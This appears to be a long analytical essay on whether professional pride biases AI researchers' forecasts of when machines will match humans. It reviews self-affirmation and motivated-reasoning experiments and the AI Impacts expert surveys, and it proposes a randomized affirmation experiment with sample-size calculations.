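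General intelligence seems to reduce motivated reasoning in some cases and strengthen it in others. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on politicised subjects such as climate change and public health. People with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the news contradicted their own positions. On some topics, though, higher ability made motivated judgments stronger. More complex topics also produced more motivated reasoning, which may affect forecasts of when machines will overtake people at everything, since that question is very complex.

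Jonathan Koehler (1993) ran two experiments on scientists. In one, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences judged the quality of research reports that agreed or disagreed with beliefs they held. In the other, Koehler surveyed scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he took their addresses from parapsychological and sceptical organisations. In both experiments, participants rated the reports they agreed with as better. Among the students, the difference was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

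Scientific training clearly didn't make these scientists indifferent to a study's conclusion. But the difference was smaller when Koehler asked about something specific, such as whether the randomisation was adequate, than when he asked about quality in general. Koehler also pointed out that a scientist might be able to defend the whole pattern as correct reasoning.

Having to defend a judgment may help more than training does. Kunda reviews experiments in which people with no preferred answer reasoned more carefully and made fewer errors when they expected to justify their views to others. She suspected that the same pressure could make people with a preferred answer more biased, since they would put more effort into justifying it, but she knew of no serious test. Telling people to be objective about capital punishment had no effect on their bias, but asking them how they would have judged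 the same study if it had found the opposite removed it.

### When disagreement needs no motive

Koehler defends his scientists by pointing out that a surprising result is itself some evidence that a study went wrong. Suppose a study reports that a program can do a radiologist's job. Before seeing the result, two readers agree that the study has a 50% chance of being sound, but one puts the chance that the program can do the job at 20% and the other at 80%. If the study is sound, it reports the truth. If it is flawed, it is equally likely to report success or failure.

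By Bayes' rule, a reader whose prior was *p* should now put the chance that the study is sound at *p* / (*p* + 0.5). This is 29% for the doubtful reader and 62% for the confident one. They disagree sharply about the study's quality, though neither wants the program to succeed or fail.

Both readers should nevertheless triple their odds, because a report of success has a 75% chance of appearing if the program can do the job and a 25% chance if it can't. The doubtful reader goes from 20% to 43% and the confident one from 80% to 92%. If the doubtful reader instead discounts the study using his new, lower opinion of it, and then combines it with his prior, he reaches only 31% because he has counted the same doubt twice. This mistake biases his forecasts towards later dates even if nothing threatens anyone's standing.

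Measuring how far people change their minds is therefore better than asking them to grade the study, but it works only if they already agreed on how reliable such studies are, and AI researchers often don't. Someone who has seen several impressive demonstrations prove misleading has good reason to give the next one less weight, and that experience has probably also made them a sceptic.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) apply this criticism to experiments on politics. Researchers can randomly assign the evidence people see but not their politics, and people with different politics also differ in what they already believe about the subject and whom they trust. If Democrats and Republicans respond differently to the same study, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparisons between threatened and unthreatened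 AI researchers have the same problem.

It also affects the evidence on how people judge AI today. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (2025) reports two preregistered studies of German citizens. They found that attitudes towards AI caused substantial motivated reasoning in all three policy areas tested, while opinions on how strictly to regulate AI did so only in some cases. The studies are good evidence that people's attitudes influence how they read information about AI. But someone may dislike AI because he has seen it perform badly, and then his attitude is partly a belief about what it can do. Edwards and Smith (1996) took it as widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments more when they disagree with them, but even they attributed this to prior beliefs. Sherman and Kunda noticed that people examined threatening claims about as critically as the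 claim that caffeine might be good for them, which they found merely implausible.

One way to reduce the problem is to compare people who know the same things but have different amounts to lose. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. An equivalent study for AI would compare two groups of researchers who know the same things about a program, when only one group has built its reputation on the skill the program learned.

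### Thaler's design

The economist Michael Thaler found a more exact solution in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asks people a factual question with a numerical answer and gets each person's median guess, the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. He then shows them a message that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. The message is equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. People don't know which source they got, and he asks them to estimate the chance that it was the truthful one.

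An unbiased person should always put the chance that the source is truthful at 50%. To them, the message "higher" is equally likely to come from a truthful source when the answer is above their median guess (½ × ½ = ¼) and from a lying source when the answer is below it (also ¼). The same is true of "lower". Prior beliefs can't make one message more credible than the other, because the median guess already reflects them. Thaler found that people in the United States trusted the source more when its message favoured their political party.

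This design would work for facts about existing machines. A researcher could ask mathematicians to guess how many of fifty unpublished problems a new program had solved, then tell them that the true number was higher or lower than their guess. If mathematicians gave "higher" a 40% chance of being true and "lower" a 60% chance, doubts about the program wouldn't explain the difference. The design wouldn't work for the arrival date of superhuman machines, because nobody knows the true date and so nobody can write the truthful message.

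A careless guess might give someone good reason to trust "lower", for example if their real median is 27 but they round it up to 30. A mathematician may also want the number to be low for reasons other than pride, such as fear of losing a job. Threatening the standing of a randomly chosen half of the mathematicians first would help with both problems, since rounding and job worries should be about equally common in the two halves.

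### Meikle and Bonner's experiments

The experiments in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) come closest to testing motivated reasoning about the future of AI. In two experiments, Meikle and Bonner asked members of the public how AI and humans might interact decades from now. For one question, participants imagined that in 20 years AIs were as intelligent as humans, and said how positive they felt about that future. According to the University of Kansas article, participants underestimated AI's capabilities, and they rejected the unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves.

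The most useful part of the result is that participants rejected the consequences of a growth rate they had chosen themselves. If the experimenters had supplied the rate, participants could have rejected the consequences because they didn't believe the rate. Since they chose it, a difference in prior beliefs about the speed of progress doesn't explain the rejection.

They may not have realised what follows from it, though. Someone who predicts that AI's abilities will double every two years has predicted a roughly thousandfold increase in 20 years, and exponential growth bias could keep him from seeing this even if he has no wish to avoid it. The University of Kansas article contains an accidental example. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much, and presumably nobody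 involved made the error because they preferred the smaller number.

Meikle's dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), treats exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning as separate causes. It argues that the first leaves people unaware of how fast technology will change, and that the second then makes them reject the consequences they dislike. One of his studies tested whether people reject the unwelcome consequences of exponential growth and accept the desirable ones. This is a good comparison because someone who is simply bad at compounding should underestimate how soon AI will cure diseases as much as how soon it will take jobs. It works only if the two kinds of consequence are equally plausible.

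The experiments can't show which wish is responsible. The unwelcome consequences that Meikle lists include mass unemployment, machines that surpass human abilities and danger to human survival, and a person could dread any of these without caring about professional standing. In a closer test, AI researchers in two specialities, such as translation and computer vision, would predict how fast AI will improve and then judge what their own predictions imply for both fields. If wounded pride matters, each group should resist the conclusion mainly for its own field. But experts also know more about the obstacles in their own fields, so the experimenters would have to give both groups the same account of what remains difficult in each.

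## Experiments that raise or lower the threat

Threatened and unthreatened experts usually already hold different beliefs about AI, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the threat. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whose standing to threaten or protect, then giving everyone the same evidence. The groups will be alike on average in everything else, so if their forecasts differ by more than chance would explain, the intervention must have caused the difference.

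It is hard to change the threat without also changing the evidence. Showing a programmer a program that writes better code than she does may threaten her, but it also gives her a good reason to expect capable machines sooner. The threat might push her forecast later while the evidence pushes it earlier. Psychologists have mostly tried to reduce the threat instead, by having people think about something unrelated to the subject to make them feel more secure.

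### Self-affirmation

The psychologist Claude Steele set out the theory behind this in *The Psychology of Self-Affirmation* (1988). People want to see themselves as "adaptively and morally adequate" (Steele's phrase, quoted in Tracy Epton's summary of the theory). Their sense of worth comes from many sources, such as being a loyal friend or good at a job, and bad news about one source threatens the whole. They can defend themselves by rejecting the news, or they can restore their sense of worth by thinking about another source, which leaves them with less need to reject the news. According to the theory, a chess player who has been thinking about what a good father he is should find it easier to admit that a computer plays better chess.

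Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tested the idea on students who strongly supported or strongly opposed capital punishment. The first experiment went as follows:

1. Earlier in the term, the students rated how important various traits and values were to them, such as a sense of humour, athletic skill and friendships. The list left out religion and family values, which might have affected their views on capital punishment.
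2. In the laboratory, an experimenter told each student that the study was about memory, because people resist persuasion when they know it is coming.
3. Half of the students, chosen at random, described experiences in which their top-rated value had been important and had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten or drunk in the past 48 hours.
4. Each student read a four-page scientific report, invented by the researchers, that contradicted the student's own view.
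5. The students then judged the report's authors and gave their own opinions about capital punishment.

The comparison task was a list of meals because Cohen and colleagues had found that students use almost any reflective task to affirm themselves.

Among the 72 students in this experiment, those who had affirmed a value responded more favourably to the report. But their attitudes to capital punishment moved only 1.74 points towards the report on a 13-point scale, compared with 1.56 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Cohen and colleagues then tried a stronger affirmation on 80 Stanford students, telling half of them that they had scored in the top 5% on a test of social perceptiveness. These students moved 1.93 points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.25 for the others. About 62% of the affirmed students moved at least two points, compared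 with 40% of the rest.

The third experiment is evidence that affirmation does not simply make people agreeable. If it did, affirmed AI researchers might accept any impressive claim about a new program, and their earlier forecast dates would not be evidence that threat had been holding them back. The experiment's 64 participants read a debate about abortion and rated both debaters on nine-point scales. Students who had not affirmed themselves rated the debater on their own side 1.74 points higher than the opponent, compared with 1.00 point higher among affirmed students. The affirmed students were harsher on their own side, and their slightly higher ratings of the opponent could have been due to chance. The exercise also had no clear effect on their mood.

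### Gamers and research on violent games

In *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015) studied a threat to a group. They asked video game players to comment on research into whether violent games cause aggression.

In one experiment, Nauroth and colleagues asked 655 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, to read summaries of two studies, one finding that violent games increase aggression and the other finding that they don't. They varied which summary described which method, so that neither conclusion always came with the better one. The more strongly people identified as gamers, the worse they rated the study that found harm (a correlation of 0.29), but identification had almost no relation to their ratings of the other study. People who identified strongly as gamers were also more likely to criticise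 the methods of the study that found harm, for example by complaining that it had too few participants.

These people may have been defending their group, but they may also have known from experience that games had not made them violent. To separate the two explanations, Nauroth and colleagues gave 459 other people an easy word test and a summary of the study that found harm. They told some that they had personally scored above average, told others that gamers as a group score above average and non-gamers below, and gave the rest no feedback.

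Among gamers who got no feedback, each extra point on a six-point scale of identification as a gamer multiplied the odds of posting a purely negative comment by 1.71. Among those who had heard gamers praised, gamers who identified strongly were no more likely to post such a comment than those who identified weakly. Praising gamers personally also reduced negative comments, but by about the same amount for both groups. Because Nauroth and colleagues assigned the praise at random, the gamers' prior knowledge can't explain these differences.

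However, neither kind of praise changed how people rated the research. The gamers apparently attacked it less in public but thought just as badly of it. An AI researcher whose pride is hurt might write a scathing post about a new model and still forecast the same date as before in an anonymous survey. To show that threat biases forecasts, an experimenter would therefore have to measure forecasts rather than hostile comments.

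### Attempts to correct political beliefs

Most later tests of factual beliefs come from politics, and their results have been poor. In *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, Nyhan and Reifler (2017) report three experiments on facts that some Americans would find unwelcome. They randomly decided who would do an affirmation exercise and, separately, who would see a graph of the correct figures.

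The first experiment, in 2008, concerned insurgent attacks in Iraq, which had fallen after the United States sent more troops. Among people who wanted the troops withdrawn, 56% of those who got neither the affirmation exercise nor the graph said that attacks had risen or stayed the same. Affirmation alone reduced this to 40%, the graph alone to 33%, and both together to 38%. Affirmation therefore did not make people more receptive to the graph, although the theory predicts that it should.

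The second experiment was about job growth under President Obama. Affirmation again had no clear effect on people who saw the graph. Without the graph, it reduced wrong answers from 93% to 69% among people who disapproved of Obama's handling of the economy and thought the economy was the most important issue. But Nyhan and Reifler looked at this subgroup only after they didn't find the effect they expected among everyone who disapproved. In the third experiment, on global warming, affirmation alone seemed to help Republicans who didn't identify strongly with their party, but strong Republicans seemed to benefit only if they also saw a graph.

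Different groups benefited in different experiments, which is common when a researcher divides a sample into many groups and some differ by chance. If the effects of affirmation alone are real, some of these people may have known the right answer all along and found it uncomfortable to give, since they had received no new information. Researchers in a forecasting survey might similarly believe one date and report a later one. That would still distort the survey, but they would be misreporting a belief rather than reasoning their way to a later date.

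*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) brought together 11 experiments by eight research teams, on subjects including conspiracy theories, climate change, immigration and hostility towards the other party. Affirmation had no overall effect in any of them. In theory, it should mainly affect people who feel threatened, so Lyons and colleagues also estimated the extra effect on those people. With every outcome rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.120 to 0.083). In the largest experiment, with about 3,800 people, the extra effect on belief in conspiracy theories was 0.02 or less.

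These results overlap with Nyhan and Reifler's, since their three experiments are among the 11. For the Iraq and jobs experiments, the main analysis also left out everyone who had not seen a graph, and those were the people on whom affirmation had seemed to work. Lyons and colleagues had also asked other researchers for unpublished "file drawer" studies, which tend to be failed experiments. The pooled estimate is less precise than it looks. If the standard deviation of answers is about a quarter of the scale, the interval runs from a decrease of nearly half a standard deviation to an increase of a third of one.

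The published successes probably overstate the effect of affirmation. Lyons and colleagues list 13 earlier experiments on political subjects, all of which reported some effect. Seven of them had 115 participants or fewer, and most found the effect only under particular conditions, which varied from study to study. In three experiments on Obama's approval ratings, the p-values (the chance of a result at least that large if affirmation did nothing) were 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043. Journals usually treat 0.05 as the cutoff. Three results that close to the cutoff could come from a real effect or from publishing only results that pass it.

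### Health, education and well-being

Self-affirmation has worked better elsewhere. Reviewers usually report its effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 means the two groups' averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen affirmed person would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected if affirmation had no effect.

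Health messages are the closest of these uses to the question about forecasts, because a smoker who reads about lung cancer has a reason to find fault with the evidence. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, a meta-analysis, found that affirmation made people more willing to accept such messages. It also increased their intentions to change, with an effect size of 0.14, and changed their behaviour, with an effect size of 0.32. It is a little strange that behaviour changed more than intentions, because if affirmation worked by making people take the evidence seriously, one would expect intentions to change at least as much.

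*A meta-analysis of the effect of values affirmation on academic achievement* (Wu, Spreckelsen and Cohen, 2021) found 58 relevant classroom studies and an overall effect on the achievement of students whose social identity was under threat. *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings* reports an average effect of 0.41 across academic and personal outcomes, but notes that several recent studies found little or no effect. Lyons and colleagues cite large school replications that suggest the effects are fragile, though a later district-wide study was more encouraging.

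The most recent of these meta-analyses, *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025), combined 129 tests from 67 articles. Affirmation improved how people saw themselves (average effect size 0.32) and their general well-being (0.29), and reduced psychological barriers (0.22). All 67 articles were published, so these averages will be too high if journals rejected studies that found no effect. Lyons and colleagues also point to evidence of publication bias in other self-affirmation research, such as work on students facing negative stereotypes.

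Small benefits for threatened students and for people reading health warnings have held up across dozens of studies, although the true effects may be smaller than the averages. The effects on political beliefs have not held up. AI researchers making forecasts may fear the answer, as smokers reading a health warning do, but they also belong to camps and have often defended their views in public, as people do in politics.

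### Professionals judging AI

No one seems to have published an experiment that affirmed or threatened the professional status of AI researchers, or other experts, before asking them to forecast AI. The closest are two experiments that Mark Peecher and colleagues ran with experienced auditors in the Netherlands, described in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026). Some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute to work. The auditors then worked through an apparently unrelated audit case in which some of the advice relied heavily on AI.

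Auditors who had written about their weakest skill were more likely to severely discount good AI-supported advice, while those who had written about their strengths relied on it much more. Thinking about a professional weakness gives people, if anything, a reason to rely more on others' advice, so the result looks defensive. Peecher and colleagues also suspect that many auditors feel inadequate about AI even without being prompted.

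Of these experiments, this one is the best evidence that threat affects how professionals treat AI. But the auditors were judging advice in front of them, not forecasting what machines will be able to do in 20 years. Peecher and colleagues also proposed a different kind of threat, in which auditors feel unskilled at using AI when their firms make it a priority. An auditor can feel this without thinking that a machine is about to surpass him at auditing.

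In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a master's dissertation, Nunes (2026) randomly assigned 200 people with some work experience to an affirmation exercise or a control task, and had them read about an employer introducing an AI system. Affirmation made people feel better but did not change their job insecurity, their trust in AI or their acceptance of it. Perhaps reading about an imaginary employer didn't threaten them much, so affirmation had little threat to reduce.

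### The missing experiment

The direct test would add an affirmation exercise to a survey of AI researchers. Before the forecasting questions, half of the researchers, chosen at random, would write about a value important to them but unrelated to their work, such as friendship or music. The other half would list their recent meals. Everyone would then read the same short account of what current systems can do, and give the year by which they think machines are 50% likely to be able to do each of several jobs, including their own.

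The value participants affirm has to be unrelated to work, because praise for someone's AI research would also remind them how well machines perform. The exercise should also look like part of a separate study because, according to *Affirmed yet unaware* (2009), affirmation has less effect on people who know its purpose, and some AI researchers will have read about the technique.

The experimenter should compare the logarithms of the number of years until each date. Otherwise, one researcher who moves from 200 years to 300 would count as much as 20 researchers who each move from 10 years to 15, although all 21 made the same proportional change. Some researchers will answer "never", which has no logarithm. To include them, the experimenter could also compare the groups' medians, treating "never" as later than every date.

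Suppose affirmation shortens forecasts by 0.2 standard deviations, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 774 people answered the questions about full automation of labour. Splitting them in half would give 387 per group, almost exactly enough.

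An effect of 0.2 may be optimistic. If the effect were 0.14, as it was for intentions to change health behaviour, each group would need 800 people. To convert these effects into years, suppose that the standard deviation of researchers' answers is 1 in natural logarithms. An effect of 0.2 is then the difference between forecasting a milestone in 20 years and in about 24. Detecting a difference between 20 years and 21 would require about 6,600 people in each group. If the threat delays forecasts by only a year or so, a survey of AI researchers will probably never detect it.

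Asking each researcher about several jobs could make an effect of affirmation easier to detect. Some researchers give earlier dates than others for every job, and subtracting each person's forecast for other jobs from the forecast for their own removes much of this variation. If the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.7, and affirmation affects only the forecast for one's own job, about 235 people per group would be enough. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting increases the variation.

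### What the results would mean

If affirmed researchers gave earlier dates than other researchers for their own jobs but the same dates for other jobs, that would strongly support the weak version of the claim, that threat makes forecasts measurably later. It would not show whose dates were more accurate. If affirmation made the dates earlier for every job, professional pride would be a less likely explanation. The researchers might have been protecting their pride in being human, or affirmation might have made them less careful. *Affirmed yet unaware* cites one study in which affirmation led people to process information less deeply.

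Affirmed researchers might also give *later* dates, if pride in building the machines had been making their forecasts too early. Since the opposite effects could cancel out, the experimenter should ask beforehand what each person is respected for and whether they build large models. But detecting a difference between two equal subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. That would be more than 3,100 researchers, compared with 2,778 in Grace and colleagues' entire survey.

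A null result would be the hardest to interpret, because there might be no bias, or the affirmation might be too weak or come too late to remove it. *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* reports four experiments suggesting that affirmation works only if people have not yet reached a defensive conclusion, and many AI researchers settled on a forecast years ago. It would help to have them judge a new result after the affirmation, since they couldn't have already made up their minds about it.

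A null result might only slightly lower our confidence that the bias exists. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that status threat makes researchers forecast later dates. If it does, there is a 40% chance that affirmation reduces the bias enough to matter, and if affirmation works, an 80% chance that the experiment detects the change. The experiment will then find earlier dates 32% of the time if the bias exists (0.4 × 0.8), and 2.5% of the time by chance if it doesn't. A positive result would raise the probability of bias from 50% to about 93%, while a null result would lower it only to 41%. If we knew that affirmation always worked, a null result would lower it to 17%.

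A third group who wrote about their weakest professional skill, as some of the auditors did, would make a null result more informative. If neither lowering nor raising the threat changed the forecasts, we could no longer attribute that result to the affirmation exercise alone. It would also help to check that the exercises made people feel more or less secure, but Lyons and colleagues point out that asking can itself change how people feel. The experimenter could instead ask a separate group of researchers, who would do the same exercises but make no forecasts.

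## What surveys of AI researchers show

Thousands of AI researchers have made forecasts in ordinary surveys, without being threatened or reassured first. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016 Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. A 2022 round had 738 respondents. In 2023 they offered $50 each to researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. A 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again.

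The dates researchers gave in the first three rounds are now outdated because AI has changed a great deal since October 2023. They still show which jobs researchers thought would last longest, and which researchers gave later dates than others.

Most of the people invited did not reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic vaguely in their invitations, and only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The survey therefore underrepresents people with big reputations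 to protect and people whose employers profit from the technology. If both groups are biased, they are probably biased in opposite directions.

### How individual answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. A random half get the "fixed-probabilities" version, which asks how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half get the "fixed-years" version, which usually asks for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues then combine the answers as follows:

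1. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This produces a smooth curve showing the probability that the person would give for every future year.
2. For each year, they average the probabilities from all the curves.
3. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

This date can be far from what a typical respondent believes. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 5%. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%. People who expect a milestone never to arrive have a large effect on the combined forecast for later years. If they make up 30% of the sample, the others must average 71% before the combined forecast reaches 50% (0.5 / 0.7).

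In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers. He treated HLMI and full automation of labour as two wordings of one question, pooled the answers, and took the median probability for each year instead of the average. This gave a 50% date of 2073. He also replaced the gamma distribution, which often can't pass through all three of a person's points, but this made little difference. He had very low confidence that the median was better than the average, so 2073 is another reasonable summary of the same answers rather than a correction of the earlier dates.

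The two versions of the question also produce different dates. In 2023, the combined forecast was 34 years until a 50% chance of HLMI among respondents given fixed years, and 17 years among those given fixed probabilities. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the two groups should have been equally proud, well informed and hopeful.

### Researchers' forecasts for their own job

In the 2016 survey, some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do four specific jobs, and then all jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues broke the results down by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. The table gives each group's forecast of the number of years until there is a 50% chance that machines can do this.

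| | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Respondents from every region expected their own job to be automated last of the four, by a wide margin. Those who had studied in Asia put it after the automation of all occupations, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. Only 97 people in the whole 2016 survey answered the question about all occupations. The regional samples were smaller still and can easily produce such a result, so the differences between regions in this table may be mostly noise.

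The method of combining answers makes the gap look larger than it is in the raw answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain medians. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of automating AI research within 50 years and surgery within 30. In the fixed-years version, the median chance of automation within 50 years was 10% for AI research and 50% for surgery. AI research comes after surgery however the answers are analyzed, but the delay could be 20 years or 80.

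In 2023, respondents still expected machines to take over the AI researcher's job later than the surgeon's, and also later than the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Placing it after HLMI is another contradiction, because HLMI means that machines can do every task better than people, including an AI researcher's tasks.

Two smaller results from 2023 also seem to reflect self-regard. Respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers more often than any other optional question. About 90.3% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey's questions. Respondents also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. They most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, sports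 and media (39).

More people answered the fixed-years version, which is about the same unpleasant event, so unpleasantness doesn't easily explain why people skipped the fixed-probabilities version. That version requires a number of years, which is hard to give for someone who thinks machines will never do the job and doesn't realise that "never" is an acceptable answer. When respondents were asked about the last job, they had just made a forecast about AI researchers, so that occupation was fresh in their minds. The other four of the five most popular categories received 221 answers in total, so most respondents who chose one of the five named work outside their own broad field.

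### Pride or familiarity?

The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that people see the difficulty of work they know in detail, an explanation that doesn't involve pride. An AI researcher thinking about surgery may picture steady hands and a scalpel. A surgeon would also think of deciding whether to operate, finding something unexpected inside the patient, and dealing with a junior colleague who has frozen. AI researchers know the equivalent difficulties in their own field, such as working out whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the code has a bug.

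If Alexander is right, the researchers' forecast for AI research may be reasonable and their forecast for surgery too early, because they left out most of what surgeons do. Pride, by contrast, would make only their forecast for AI research wrong.

Surveying surgeons would not show whether familiarity or pride causes the late dates, because both explanations predict that surgeons would give late dates for surgery and early ones for AI research. It would be more useful to ask researchers about parts of their work that they know well but take no pride in, such as filing expense claims or scheduling a meeting for six people. Researchers should give later dates for these chores than outsiders do if familiarity is the cause, but not if pride is. Surveys could also include people who know AI research in detail but have no reputation for it, such as long-serving laboratory administrators.

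The 2023 survey allows a rough version of this comparison because it asked about narrow research tasks as well as the whole job. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download an open-source language model and improve it through further training. They expected it to take more than ten years before AI could replicate a published machine learning study, or carry out a new one and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. But they still expected AI to do both before HLMI arrived and before surgery was automated.

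Surveyed AI researchers expected machines to write papers for leading conferences before they could replace surgeons. Researchers get much of their reputation from such papers, so if they were protecting it, one might expect them to put this task very late. They gave the late date to the job of AI researcher as a whole. Perhaps they were protecting themselves by defining the job more broadly, or perhaps they were just remembering how much else it involves. The forecasts for tasks and occupations also used different standards. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, while an occupation required machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

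### Reputation and seniority

If people with more to lose are more biased, famous and senior researchers should give later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2016 Grace and colleagues tested whether citations and years since starting a PhD predicted respondents' dates, and neither clearly did. A rise of one standard deviation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with dates about 10% nearer, and the same rise in seniority with dates about 10% further away. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

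However, the test could have missed a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority runs from dates about 15% nearer to dates about 42% further away. If a typical researcher expects HLMI in 40 years, a researcher one standard deviation more senior could expect it in 57 years, and the result would still be consistent with that. In 2023 Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of citations or time in the field, but each group they compared had only 36 to 65 people.

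A 2016 survey provides some evidence of doubt among the most distinguished researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) recounts that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 80 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. But Etzioni asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is more demanding than HLMI. He also offered only four answers, so Fellows who expected superintelligence in 26 years had to choose the same answer as those who expected it in 200.

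Reputation may be a poor measure of status threat. Among doctors and mathematicians, younger people seemed to feel more threatened, and a researcher with many citations for building language models could be hoping for early success. Senior researchers have also seen more predictions fail, which would give them a reason to forecast later dates regardless of their standing. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than for the automation of respondents' own jobs, where pride should have the most effect.

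### How the forecasts changed

Researchers' combined forecast dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were all later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but the date for their own job was earlier. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. Among people who saw the fixed-probabilities version, the average forecast, excluding the most extreme answers, moved earlier by about 22 years for AI researchers, about six for surgeons, three or four for retail salespeople, and hardly at all for truck drivers.

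People who discount unwelcome evidence change their minds more slowly. If researchers discounted such evidence only when forecasting the automation of their own job, that forecast should have moved less than the others. Self-regard could explain both a late date and a rapid retreat from it if language models had become so good at writing code that even a proud researcher had to give way. But it is then hard to think of a change in the forecast that self-regard wouldn't explain.

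The comparison is imperfect because the forecast date for AI researchers' own job started much later than the others, so it had more room to move earlier. AI Impacts also notes that it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. The wider range of publication venues probably mattered less, because people who had published at the two original conferences gave similar answers to everyone else. The own-job date moved a long way but remained the latest of the four, so this result is evidence about how researchers respond to new information rather than about where they started.

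Grace and colleagues also tried to estimate when HLMI would arrive without asking for a date. They asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, how long they had worked there, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance, the rest will take 20 years at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, while people who answered the direct question gave a combined forecast of 24 years for HLMI. Most respondents thought progress had sped up, so 19 years is probably longer than they expected their areas to take.

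Respondents therefore didn't seem to think that their own specialities would resist machines for unusually long. If they had wanted to believe this, they could easily have said that their area had covered 5% of the distance instead of 20%. But that would also have belittled their own contribution, so a proud researcher might instead exaggerate the progress. The question is also about the tasks that an area studies, not about doing the research. A speech recognition expert loses no standing when a program recognises speech, and may well become famous for it.

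### Why "every task" comes before "every job"

In all three rounds, the combined date for full automation of labour was more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI. In 2023 the dates were 2116 for full automation and 2047 for HLMI. The plain 2023 medians, which Adamczewski reports, are also far apart. When the question fixed the probability at 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. When it fixed the time at 20 years, the median probability was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

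If anything, HLMI should come later than the automation of every occupation. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every job, but a machine could perhaps take over every occupation and still be worse than people at some task that nobody does for a living.

One possible reason, which Grace and colleagues point out, is that respondents reached the two questions differently. People who forecast HLMI got the question directly and were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast full automation were not told this. They first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. By the time they reached the question about all occupations, they had spent several minutes thinking about jobs that are hard to automate. Someone who gets the HLMI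 question directly may imagine a generally clever machine without thinking of a particular job it could not do.

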